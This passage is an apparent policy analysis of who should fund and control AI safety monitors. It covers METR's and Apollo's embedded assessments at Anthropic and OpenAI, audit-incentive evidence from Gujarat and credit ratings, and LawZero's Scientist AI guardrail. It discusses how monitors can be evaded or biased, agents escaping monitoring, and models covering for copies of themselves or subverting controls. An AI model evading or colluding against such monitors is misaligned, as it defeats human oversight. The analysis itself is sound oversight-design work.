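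A monitor also has to be connected to the agents it is supposed to watch. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, its assessment of the dangers of its own models, describes a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran unmonitored and unrestricted. To its credit, Anthropic disclosed this itself. A more intelligent monitor would not have helped, because no monitor was watching those agents.

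### Why a developer might do the job best

Developers can connect a monitor to anything they like without negotiating with anyone.

Developers can also begin oversight early. A new model may be in use inside the company for months before the public hears of it. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, counts the day a model became available to most employees among the most useful dates in METR's work at Anthropic, because an unreleased model can already be helping to build its successor. An in-house monitor can be running on that day, whereas an outside organisation first has to learn that the model exists, then agree terms and pass security checks.

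The people who trained a model are also likely to know the most about what went wrong during training. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR why outside researchers need to interview employees: "They help you find your blind spots."

It is also arguably fair for developers to pay for their own oversight. The company that creates the risk pays to control it and can pass the cost on to its customers, much as a factory pays for its own filters. But this applies only to the oversight the company decides to buy. If it skips a check and an accident results, other people bear much of the harm.

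One argument against this arrangement is that the same managers divide chips between monitoring and products, and the reports about the Superalignment team suggest that monitoring loses out. A strict monitor also blocks useful work by the company's own engineers, who will want it loosened. And a developer that uses one copy of its best model to monitor another, as Wiblin believed Anthropic was doing with Mythos, risks having both copies miss the same problem.

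These problems would be less serious if outsiders could tell a good monitor from a bad one by reading what the developer publishes. METR's reviews of Anthropic are a fairly direct test of whether they can.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but not with the evidence for it. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR thought was too small and poorly framed, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had seen only the original report. Other evidence, including METR's own tests of the model, persuaded it.

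The October review is more relevant to monitoring. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the risk that Anthropic's models would cause catastrophic harm by acting against their makers' intentions. Their best guess was that this risk was indeed low in July 2026, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

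That last finding counts against relying on a developer's own account. A careful reader of the public report would have overestimated the monitor, even though Anthropic does not seem to have lied. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold the examples, since a description of how a monitor fails helps anyone trying to evade it.

On the other hand, Anthropic let METR publish this review, although it had the right to veto it or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed some wording after feedback from the company but none of its conclusions. This is good evidence that Anthropic will tolerate criticism, but weaker evidence about vetoes in general, because a review that a company blocked would probably never become public.

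In November METR published a much deeper study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff had spent eleven weeks at the company, where they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times. The study was not about monitors, but the speed matters to anyone paying for one, because at double the old pace a monitor that is one year out of date misses what used to be two years of progress.

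This time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists the missing material as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said the information was confidential and could speed up other developers. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the cuts would make METR's work harder for outsiders to verify, but defended them on the same grounds and because the details had commercial value.

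McCandlish has a point. If the worry is that AI is advancing too quickly, publishing the methods that speed it up would add to the problem. But the public needs largely the same information to judge how worried to be. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR as implying that it has a stronger case than the one it could publish. That may be right, but METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers can't check that evidence themselves, so they have to trust METR.

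The access was still worth having. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. In the private version, according to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. Its companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low but judged that they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Access let METR correct an impression that the public could not have corrected, though nearly four months after that date.

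### The terms for embedded assessors

METR's staff at Anthropic are embedded assessors, outside evaluators with employee-like access inside a developer. Earlier outside testing mostly looked at a model shortly before its release. OpenAI, for example, has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. Embedded assessors are also supposed to see how models are trained and used inside the company.

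In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company host such a team, and committed Anthropic to doing so. He compared the team to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised employee-like access too. NPR links his promise to public alarm after OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

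Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six received company equipment and workspace. They can use internal tools almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic writes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not hold its equity or depend on it financially or operationally. It is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, which have less access and narrower publication rights than METR.

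OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors, named in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, is sending six people for four months to find out whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the controls on them and whether anyone would notice. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and may test OpenAI's monitors again. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will assess the company's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

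The terms are easiest to compare for METR at Anthropic and Transluce at OpenAI. Transluce set out its conditions in detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing, from October 2026 | Six weeks, from early December 2026 |
| Payment | None, but Anthropic supplies free use of its models | None, but OpenAI covers the cost of computing |
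| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk team | A handful of models and selected tests and records; OpenAI decides on further requests |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can request redaction of intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | OpenAI sees the report in advance; Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |

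Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Von Arx made the same complaint about the whole programme in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee outside a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for this kind of work yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots because OpenAI ran them voluntarily, but finds that they fall short of what Altman promised.

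Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. OpenAI also can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain its limits in public as an essential part of the agreement. These protections are useful, but readers mostly learn from them that something is missing, not what it is.

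OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles OpenAI set in September include time to fix problems before a report comes out. A delay makes sense when assessors find a hole in a monitor, since publishing it early would help attackers and perhaps the agents it monitors. A delay is harder to justify when they find that the monitor has too few staff or checks too little traffic, because nobody can exploit that in the same way and it may take public pressure to get it fixed.

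Neither METR nor Transluce takes money from the company it is assessing, which removes the most obvious threat to independence. METR can afford this because other donors committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* extends the rule to all its risk assessments, for which it accepts only access and free use of models.

An overseer that takes no fees can still be captured, meaning that it drifts toward the interests of those it oversees. Bot Mutiny reports that METR acknowledges its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. An assessor can assess little without access, so a threat to withdraw it could work much like a threat to stop paying. Jobs are another route to capture. One member of METR's team had discussed a role with Anthropic and declined an offer, so METR had a colleague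 without that conflict review the person's work. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report that Mowshowitz relays, and Goodfire turned it down. OpenAI's protocol does cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

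This was written in September, before Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's reports, and a captured assessor would be unlikely to produce the November findings. METR said publicly that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own warning threshold and that the company had redacted the best evidence. The objection about authority is stronger, because Anthropic's arrangement is voluntary, while a bank cannot ask its supervisors to leave.

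Developers accept some common terms when they all take part. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI joined the same exercise in early 2026 on the risks from AI agents used inside the companies. The companies could redact material there too, but METR states that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, nothing they removed was important to its conclusions. A company may find it easier to share information when its rivals are doing the same.

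### Outside auditors under the White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the companies signed on 29 September 2026, extends outside checks to more developers. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. Anthropic describes the relevant part as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in early December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. It also reported that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

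The auditors are therefore due a month before the standards, so they may have to start by choosing their own tests or accepting the company's.

The Accord is voluntary, and companies may be able to satisfy it by doing fairly little. OpenAI presents its four pilots as meeting its commitments, and Mowshowitz finds this plausible. Transluce's six-week pilot will not be over by the 31 December deadline, and Apollo's four-month pilot will run well into 2027, so OpenAI will have signed agreements by the deadline but few if any findings.

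The companies will also hire the auditors themselves. Economists have tested in other industries whether auditors report differently when the audited firm pays them, and the results matter here.

Even a very good audit does a different job from a monitor, because auditors look at a sample of records from time to time, while a monitor used as a guardrail has to judge each action before it happens. Audits could make an in-house monitor more trustworthy by measuring how much it misses and checking whether every agent is connected to it. That would be a cheap improvement on the present arrangement and might reduce the need for a separate model. But auditors would need to see the monitoring system itself, and the METR and Transluce terms show how much of that a developer can withhold or keep from being published.

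### Access for an outside payer

If a government or a charity paid the whole $1.3 billion for an oversight-only model, no developer would have any say in its budget. The model could then do much of the work of overseeing customers' agents without a developer's help. For example, a bank that runs an agent in its own systems can send the agent's proposed actions through any guardrail it chooses.

To watch the agents that work inside a developer, however, the outside monitor would need the developer's cooperation at every step. These agents include models more capable than any the public can use. To learn what misbehaviour looks like in the newest models, the monitor would need records of real incidents, which the developer holds. If the monitor's operator had to accept a rule like the one that binds Transluce, it could not tell the public how often the monitor had caught an internal-only model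 doing something dangerous. The developer would also decide where the funder's independent model could work and for how long.

Offering the model for free is unlikely to change this. A company that spends $1.3 billion on computing every 12 days won't give up control of its most sensitive systems to save that amount once. It might do so for credibility if customers, insurers or regulators stopped believing its reports about its own monitor. Anthropic's decision to give METR access suggests that credibility matters to it to some extent. Otherwise, the law would have to require access. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress ask for the unredacted METR report and subpoena Anthropic to get it. A legislature could also give an outside monitor a standing right to connect to a developer's internal agents, similar to bank supervisors' right to inspect a bank's books. A funder would do well to have such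 a right, or a signed agreement that the developer can't cancel at will, before it pays for the training run.

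## Does the payer change the findings? Pollution audits in Gujarat and credit ratings

Under the White House Accord, AI developers will choose and pay the auditors who check them. The Indian state of Gujarat set up pollution audits on the same basis in 1996, and a later randomised trial there gives the best evidence on how such auditors report.

### The Gujarat trial

The High Court of Gujarat ordered the audits because the state's inspections weren't enforcing pollution limits. Each year, plants in certain highly polluting categories had to hire a private audit firm. The auditors visited each plant in three seasons, measured pollutants in its air and waste water, and reported to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. On paper, the rules were strict. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false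 reports.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that auditing a textile plant properly cost an estimated 40,000 rupees, then about $800, but plants reported paying 24,000 on average. The low prices alone suggested that many auditors were skipping measurements.

The trial covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions in 2009 and 2010. The 240 control plants kept the old system, and the other 233 got a new one:

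1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the auditor's readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

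Towards the end, the colleges also re-measured a sample of the control plants, so the researchers could compare reports with actual pollution in both groups.

Under the old system, auditors reported largely fictional numbers. They reported that 7% of the control plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, while the re-checks found that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings for these particles were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the re-checks. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

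The new system cut these false reports by about 80% but didn't end them. Auditors still reported 39% of particle readings just under the limit, compared with 14% in the re-checks. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more violations at the plants under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from honest firms replacing dishonest ones.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than control plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL, the research network whose members ran the trial, puts the fall at 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Part of the difference comes from a few extremely dirty control plants, and capping their readings reduces the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

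Almost all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues put this down to enforcement. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Honest audits changed what plants did only where the regulator was likely to act on them.

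### Separating the payer from the re-checks

The trial can't show how much of this came from changing who paid. For every plant in the new system, the auditor's fee, the choice of auditor and the chance of a re-check also changed at the same time, and the sample was too small to test each change separately.

The parts probably also depend on each other. If a central pool pays but the plant still chooses the auditor, the plant can pick a lenient one. If the plant chooses and re-checks are the only change, auditors can still win work by being known as lenient. And without re-checks, an auditor can take a higher fee and keep inventing numbers.

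When the accuracy bonus began, reported pollution at plants in the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the control plants. This suggests the bonus had an effect of its own, although something else could have changed at the same time. There is also tentative evidence that auditors at control plants became more accurate when the colleges had recently re-checked their work, even though the plants still chose and paid them. If that result is right, part of the benefit doesn't require a new payer.

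An Italian reform helps separate the effect of choosing an auditor from the effect of paying one. Mayors used to choose the accountants who audited their municipal budgets. From December 2012 a random draw replaced their choice, and each municipality switched when its current auditor's term ended. Municipalities still set the auditor's fee, within the same narrow national limits as before. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, compared municipalities that had switched with those that had not yet switched. After the switch, budget surpluses rose by 8% and debt repayments by 9%. The effect was stronger where the last auditor chosen by the mayor had been in a first term and could still hope for reappointment.

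Vannutelli measured budgets, not the honesty of audit reports, and some of the effect came from the nearly 14,000 new auditors the draw attracted. Still, her results are good evidence that taking the choice of auditor away from the inspected body helps, even if how it pays doesn't change.

Re-checks seem to be the hardest part of the system to keep. Gujarat's regulator approved the new system in 2012 and adopted it in 2015, once the court had agreed. *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief by trial co-funder 3ie, reports that the regulator introduced random assignment and fixed fees but had not begun on-site re-checks by 2019. Re-checks need money and staff every year, whereas software can assign auditors at almost no cost.

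Random assignment has since spread, but it is not secure. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) made it the national rule for environmental audits but left the fees to later guidelines. Italy partly reversed it in 2019, when large municipalities regained the right to appoint the heads of their audit committees.

### Credit ratings before and after 1974

A credit rating is an agency's judgement of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Moody's, S&P and Fitch do at least 95% of corporate bond rating, according to Penn State. Investors originally paid for ratings by subscription, but the agencies later began to charge the issuers, the companies whose bonds they rate. A common explanation is that photocopiers had made it easy for investors to share ratings without paying. Moody's switched in 1970 and S&P in July 1974, so for about four years the two agencies rated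 the same bonds while issuers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P.

*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) used this gap to test whether the payer mattered. While investors were paying S&P, it rated bonds lower than Moody's did. After S&P switched to charging issuers, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. Better company finances can't easily explain this, because they should have raised Moody's ratings too. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds with higher expected fees or weaker credit, where there was more to gain from leniency.

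The rise averaged about a fifth of a rating category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this cut the interest rate on a bond by roughly 0.1 percentage points, which saved the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974. This bias is far milder than the one in Gujarat.

The higher ratings may not all be due to bias. Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, points out that a contract with the issuer should give the agency more non-public information. If companies mostly share good news, that information would legitimately raise some ratings, perhaps most for weaker companies, which are harder to judge from outside. It is less clear why better information should matter more for bonds that earn the agency higher fees.

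### Whether reputation keeps an inspector honest

The main defence of the issuer-paid model is reputation. An agency that sells good ratings to bad borrowers should eventually lose investors' trust, and then issuers would have no reason to buy its ratings. Bonsall has argued that the agencies behave responsibly for this reason.

Some evidence supports him. In *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, Qin and Zhou compared three issuer-paid agencies with Egan-Jones, which investors pay. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and no more accurate. If the payer mattered most, S&P and Fitch should have differed from Egan-Jones in the same direction.

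However, reputation seems to work least well when a lot of money is at stake. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Strobl and Xia, who compared an issuer-paid and an investor-paid agency's ratings of the same companies and found a wider gap where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business to lose. Competition doesn't seem to help, since a good reputation is worth less to an agency if its customers can easily go elsewhere. Mählmann (2011), in *Is there a relationship benefit in credit ratings*, reports Becker and Milbourn's finding that Moody's and S&P's ratings became less accurate and more favorable to issuers as Fitch gained market share.

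The worst failures were in structured debt, which banks assemble from mortgages and other loans. *Big spenders rank higher* (Treasury & Risk, 2011) cites a study of 30 years of Moody's ratings, in which 27.2% of A-rated structured debt defaulted, compared with 1.8% of A-rated corporate bonds and no A-rated government debt. The Review of Finance describes a pattern that honest mistakes, such as misjudging the housing market, don't explain well. The most generous ratings went to whichever type of debt was earning the agencies the most. In 2005 structured debt brought in 2.5 times as much revenue as corporate bonds, but by 2009 corporate bonds brought in more. Griffin and Tang, whom Duflo and colleagues also cite, found that one agency's surveillance team judged structured debt more accurately than the team closer to the business, so the agency apparently had people who could do better.

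Other payers have interests too. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an investor-paid agency, tended to upgrade bonds that offered higher yields. This suits investors who want a high return but have to set aside more capital for bonds with low ratings. An agency's owners may also influence its ratings. *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015) found that Moody's was more generous than S&P to companies in which Moody's two largest shareholders had important stakes.

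An inspector can even use a good reputation to protect clients. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found in *What Does Reputation Buy?* (2013) that some Gujarat auditors did good work under the old system. Their clients received fewer costly penalties, and the researchers suspect that these auditors used their reputations to keep the regulator away from selected plants.

### How a payer could bias a monitoring model

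The people who build a monitoring model may need to win clients, even though the model itself doesn't. There seems to be no comparable trial of AI monitors, so any lesson for them is an inference. A payer could influence the builders in at least four ways.

First, a developer that pays for the monitor could skew the training data by leaving embarrassing cases out of the incident records it supplies, or by labeling borderline ones as harmless. The model would then learn to let similar actions through. If the builder also takes its tests from those records, the tests won't reveal the gap.

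Thresholds are easier to change. Suppose a guardrail blocks any action with more than a 1% estimated chance of serious harm, and the customer complains about delays. Raising the limit to 2% would let through every action with an estimate between 1% and 2%, without any change to the model. The builder could also keep the limit at 1% and fine-tune the model until fewer estimates exceed it. That might produce the same pattern as in Gujarat, with suspiciously many estimates just under the limit. An outside examiner could check for this with little effort, although a monitor trained to avoid false alarms might show the same pattern without any pressure from the payer.

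Contract renewal gives the builder a reason to be lenient. A team usually trains several versions of a model and picks one. If the contract is up for renewal, the team may prefer the version that interrupts the customer least, without falsifying anything.

The payer may also choose the tests. Plants in Gujarat knew the audit dates in advance, so they could run their pollution controls properly on those days. A developer that knows when a test will happen and which agents it covers can prepare in the same way. If the developer can also redact the results, as OpenAI and Anthropic can with some outside assessments, readers may not learn what the tests missed.

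Favoritism toward a customer is easier to detect in a model than in an auditor. The Gujarat audit firms reported differently for different plants at the same time, whereas a fixed version of a model with fixed settings should give much the same estimate for the same record, whoever the customer is. If the builder has to register the version and the threshold, outsiders can catch special treatment for one customer by running the record again. But a bias from training would affect every customer, and rerunning the model would only reproduce it.

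### Which outputs outsiders can re-check

It is easy to test whether an AI monitor catches clear violations. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical scheme by Rahman in which the person in charge secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. An examiner could do the same with software by slipping 3,000 known violations into the traffic that a monitor checks. If the monitor caught them all, the examiner could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than one in 1,000 violations of that kind.

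Probabilities are harder to check, because a single outcome is very weak evidence of whether a 1% estimate was right. Telling reliably whether the true risk was 2% would take the outcomes of about 1,000 actions rated at 1%. For a risk of one in a million, the same test would take about 10 million actions. If the guardrail blocks an action, there is no outcome to count. Credit ratings have a similar problem, since a bond may take years to default, long after the agency has collected its fee.

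Concealed plans are probably the hardest findings to re-check. The engineering colleges in Gujarat could use the same instruments as the auditors. Someone re-checking a frontier-scale monitor would want another model of similar ability and separate origin, which would cost a further $1.3 billion in the middle case. An adapted open-weight model could give a second opinion for $30 million to $50 million, but if the two disagreed, the cheaper model might just have failed to detect the plan.

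The Italian results are encouraging because random assignment worked even though municipal auditors use more judgement than someone measuring smoke. However, a newer version of Vannutelli's study finds that the benefits increased with the auditors' expertise, which suggests that an independent overseer who doesn't understand the system won't be much use.

### Design features, from the strongest evidence to the weakest

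1. Use independent assignment, fixed pay from a central pool and random re-checks together. Only this combination has a randomised trial behind it. It suits the people who test monitors better than the monitors themselves, because Gujarat had at least 34 audit firms to draw from and there may be only one or two frontier-scale monitors. A six-person-week attack on a developer's monitor, like the one at OpenAI, costs about $58,000 at the salaries assumed earlier. A pool could therefore pay for one every quarter at each of the six companies in the Accord for about $1.4 million a year.

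2. Take the choice of overseer away from the developer, even if the developer still pays. The Italian reform supports this on a large scale, though without a randomised trial. With a single monitor there is nothing to draw at random, but an outside body could still control the version, the threshold and the renewal of the contract.

3. Pay for accuracy. The evidence is the jump in reported pollution when the bonus began in Gujarat. A monitor's builder could earn more for catching planted violations, but it would also have to lose money for false alarms, or it could collect the bonus by flagging everything.

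4. Re-check the work even if nothing else changes. The evidence from Gujarat's control plants is only tentative, but planted violations cost so little that this is worth doing anyway.

5. Move the bill from the developer to the monitor's users. S&P's switch suggests that payment by the inspected party inflates ratings, but the later comparisons don't show that investor-paid ratings are more accurate overall. Businesses that use agents may also want a lenient monitor if strict checks slow their work.

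6. Rely on the builder's reputation. This has the weakest support, especially for rare disasters, where a builder could sell a lenient monitor for years before anyone found out.

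## LawZero: from private donations to Canadian and German public money

LawZero is funded by donations and government grants, and doesn't seem to charge the companies whose agents it wants to check. That avoids the arrangement that produced false audits in Gujarat, but donors and governments can also put pressure on an overseer. The largest commitment to LawZero so far is also too small to pay for a frontier-scale monitor.

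### How Scientist AI works

An ordinary language model learns what people would say, including their mistakes and lies. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that such a model also picks up human drives like self-preservation, and that reinforcement learning then gives it goals nobody chose. Scientist AI would learn from much the same raw text, but LawZero would label the statements in it before training.

LawZero labels most statements as communication acts, which means only that somebody said them, and includes the author, source and date if it knows them. It labels a much smaller set as facts, including computer-checked proofs, the output of programs that have been run, and some scientific measurements. Engineers can choose the label for a whole database at once, so nobody has to check each statement.

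Bengio argues that proofs and program outputs can help a model find the truth even about politics or psychology, because they teach it to use one format for what is true and another for what people say. Users can then ask about any subject in the factual format, even one without verified answers. Nobody knows yet how well this carries over from mathematics to human affairs. If it carries over badly, Bengio expects the model to give probabilities far from 0 and 1, which is safer than being confidently wrong. But a guardrail that is often unsure will also block a lot of harmless work.

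During training, the model, which LawZero calls the predictor, has to explain why people said what they said. Each explanation must include a probability that the claim itself is true. Suppose 50 websites state that a supplement cures colds, and the predictor starts out giving this a 1% chance. Sellers would make the claim whether or not it was true, so the chance of finding 50 such websites might be 90% if the supplement works and 80% if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it works is now

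(0.01 × 0.9) ÷ (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.8) = 1.1%

The 50 websites barely matter, but a single positive trial would raise the probability from 1% to about 14%. This assumes that such a trial finds an effect 80% of the time when there is one and 5% of the time when there isn't.

A monitor has to make the same distinction about agents. If an agent writes that it is deleting log files to free up disk space, the communication label records only that the agent wrote this. The predictor then has to estimate whether freeing up space is the real reason.

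*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) adds a component, the Explainer, for harder questions. It generates intermediate statements, similar to the steps of a proof, and the predictor estimates how likely each one is before answering the main question. People can then read the steps behind the answer.

The guardrail uses the same predictor to compare the chance of harm if an action goes ahead with the chance if it doesn't. Bengio and colleagues make this comparison in log-odds, where the odds of an event with probability p are p ÷ (1 − p). The guardrail blocks the action if

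ln(odds of harm if it goes ahead) − ln(odds of harm if it doesn't) > α

where α is a threshold that people choose. With α at 0.69, the guardrail blocks anything that more than doubles the odds of harm. It would therefore block an action that raised the chance of a disaster from one in a million to one in 100,000, since the odds rise tenfold. But it would allow an action that raised the chance from 30% to 35%, because the odds rise by only about a quarter, even though this adds far more expected harm. Whoever sets α would probably also want a limit on the absolute increase.

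It isn't clear who will set the threshold. Bengio leaves the choice to society, while Be Giant describes the goal as giving control to the people who use and deploy AI. A bank that set its own threshold would mostly consider its own losses, so LawZero will need to decide who sets it before it has a product to sell.

### The safety argument and its assumptions

LawZero released its mathematical argument in July 2026. Its *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents the argument as a formal safety case, while Bengio and colleagues describe their arguments as "semi-formal". "Semi-formal" is more accurate, because they prove a theorem but only argue that some of its premises are plausible.

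Training a predictor starts with a random network and adjusts it to fit the data. Some of the predictors this could produce would be dangerous, meaning that even behind the guardrail they would cause serious harm more often than a chosen limit allows. To cause that much harm, a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Bengio and colleagues argue that such patterns are extremely rare among random networks and that nothing in the training pushes toward them. If so, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor.

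The claim that nothing pushes toward them depends on a condition called consequence invariance. Training may use only a fixed set of data and the starting assumptions, never the results of someone acting on a prediction. Bengio compares the resulting model to a climate model, whose forecasts don't depend on what people will do with them. A model rewarded for the accuracy of its future predictions could gain by lying now, for instance to get more computing power or to make the world easier to predict.

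The size of the risk depends on whether errors share a cause. Suppose a predictor can cause a disaster only by underestimating the danger on 100 separate questions, and each error has a one in ten chance. If the errors are independent, the chance of all 100 is one in 10^100. If they all come from one gap in the data, it could be as high as one in ten. Bengio and colleagues' guarantee is relative to the best prediction the data allow, so it doesn't cover dangers hidden by such a gap. It also excludes honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing, and deliberate misuse by people.

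The argument also assumes that LawZero can label the data properly and that nobody has selected the data to mislead the predictor. The paper gives requirements for the labeling but no finished method. A developer that left embarrassing cases out of the incident records it supplied would break the second assumption.

Consequence invariance would also restrict how LawZero develops a product. Software companies often release several versions and keep the one customers like best. If LawZero chose between predictors this way, it would be selecting them for their effects on customers, and the theorem would no longer apply. Commercial pressure to keep a lenient version would therefore threaten the theorem's guarantee as well as the monitor's strictness. LawZero could still add new observations to the training data, which Bengio expects it to do.

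The theorem's main limitation for a funder of oversight is that it doesn't establish how often the predictor will miss harmful actions by somebody else's agent. It addresses only harm from the predictor's own hidden aims. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that no guardrail can hold against a completely adversarial agent, because neural networks always make some mistakes and the agent can search for them. His solution is to train the agent and the guardrail together, so that the agent never learns to exploit cases where the guardrail's predictions are uncertain. But LawZero's first product is meant to monitor agents that other companies have trained.

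A guarantee that the monitor has no aims of its own would still be valuable, because developers can't currently rule out that a frontier model will cover for another copy of itself. Scientist AI is a direct attempt to solve that problem. *AI Safety* treats it as one part of a larger system that also needs independent verification and ordinary operational controls, which is a reasonable way to use a monitor that is honest but can make mistakes.

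### Where the money has come from

LawZero started in June 2025 with about US$30 million from donors. In August the Gates Foundation added a grant for safety benchmarks and algorithms (LawZero, 2025). Neither organization disclosed the amount, but LawZero's total funding was then just over US$35 million (Hemmadi, 2025, *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*), so the grant was probably a few million dollars. Patriquin also lists the Silicon Valley Community Foundation among the backers.

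Government money took longer. When Canada first promised support in early 2026, LawZero couldn't yet say how much it was asking for, according to The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*. In July it was still looking for federal money for staff and computing. That month, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from Nvidia to train and test parts of Scientist AI at scale, without saying how large it was.

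The large commitment came on 16 September 2026, at a conference in Montreal. Riehl (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, reports that LawZero had secured C$300 million from the two governments. LawZero and Fortin (2026), in *ALL IN 2026*, both say "up to" C$300 million, which doesn't promise the full amount. Governments may use this wording because payments depend on milestones, cover only certain costs or need approval in later budgets. Canada and Germany don't seem to have said which applies.

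They don't seem to have published each country's share, the funding period or the conditions either. Before the deal, The Gentle Light's *Ottawa plans major investment in LawZero to support AI safety*, a summary of press coverage, cited an unnamed source who said Ottawa was discussing more than $100 million. That is the only clue to Canada's share. If the figure is in Canadian dollars, Canada could be paying anything from a third of the total to nearly all of it.

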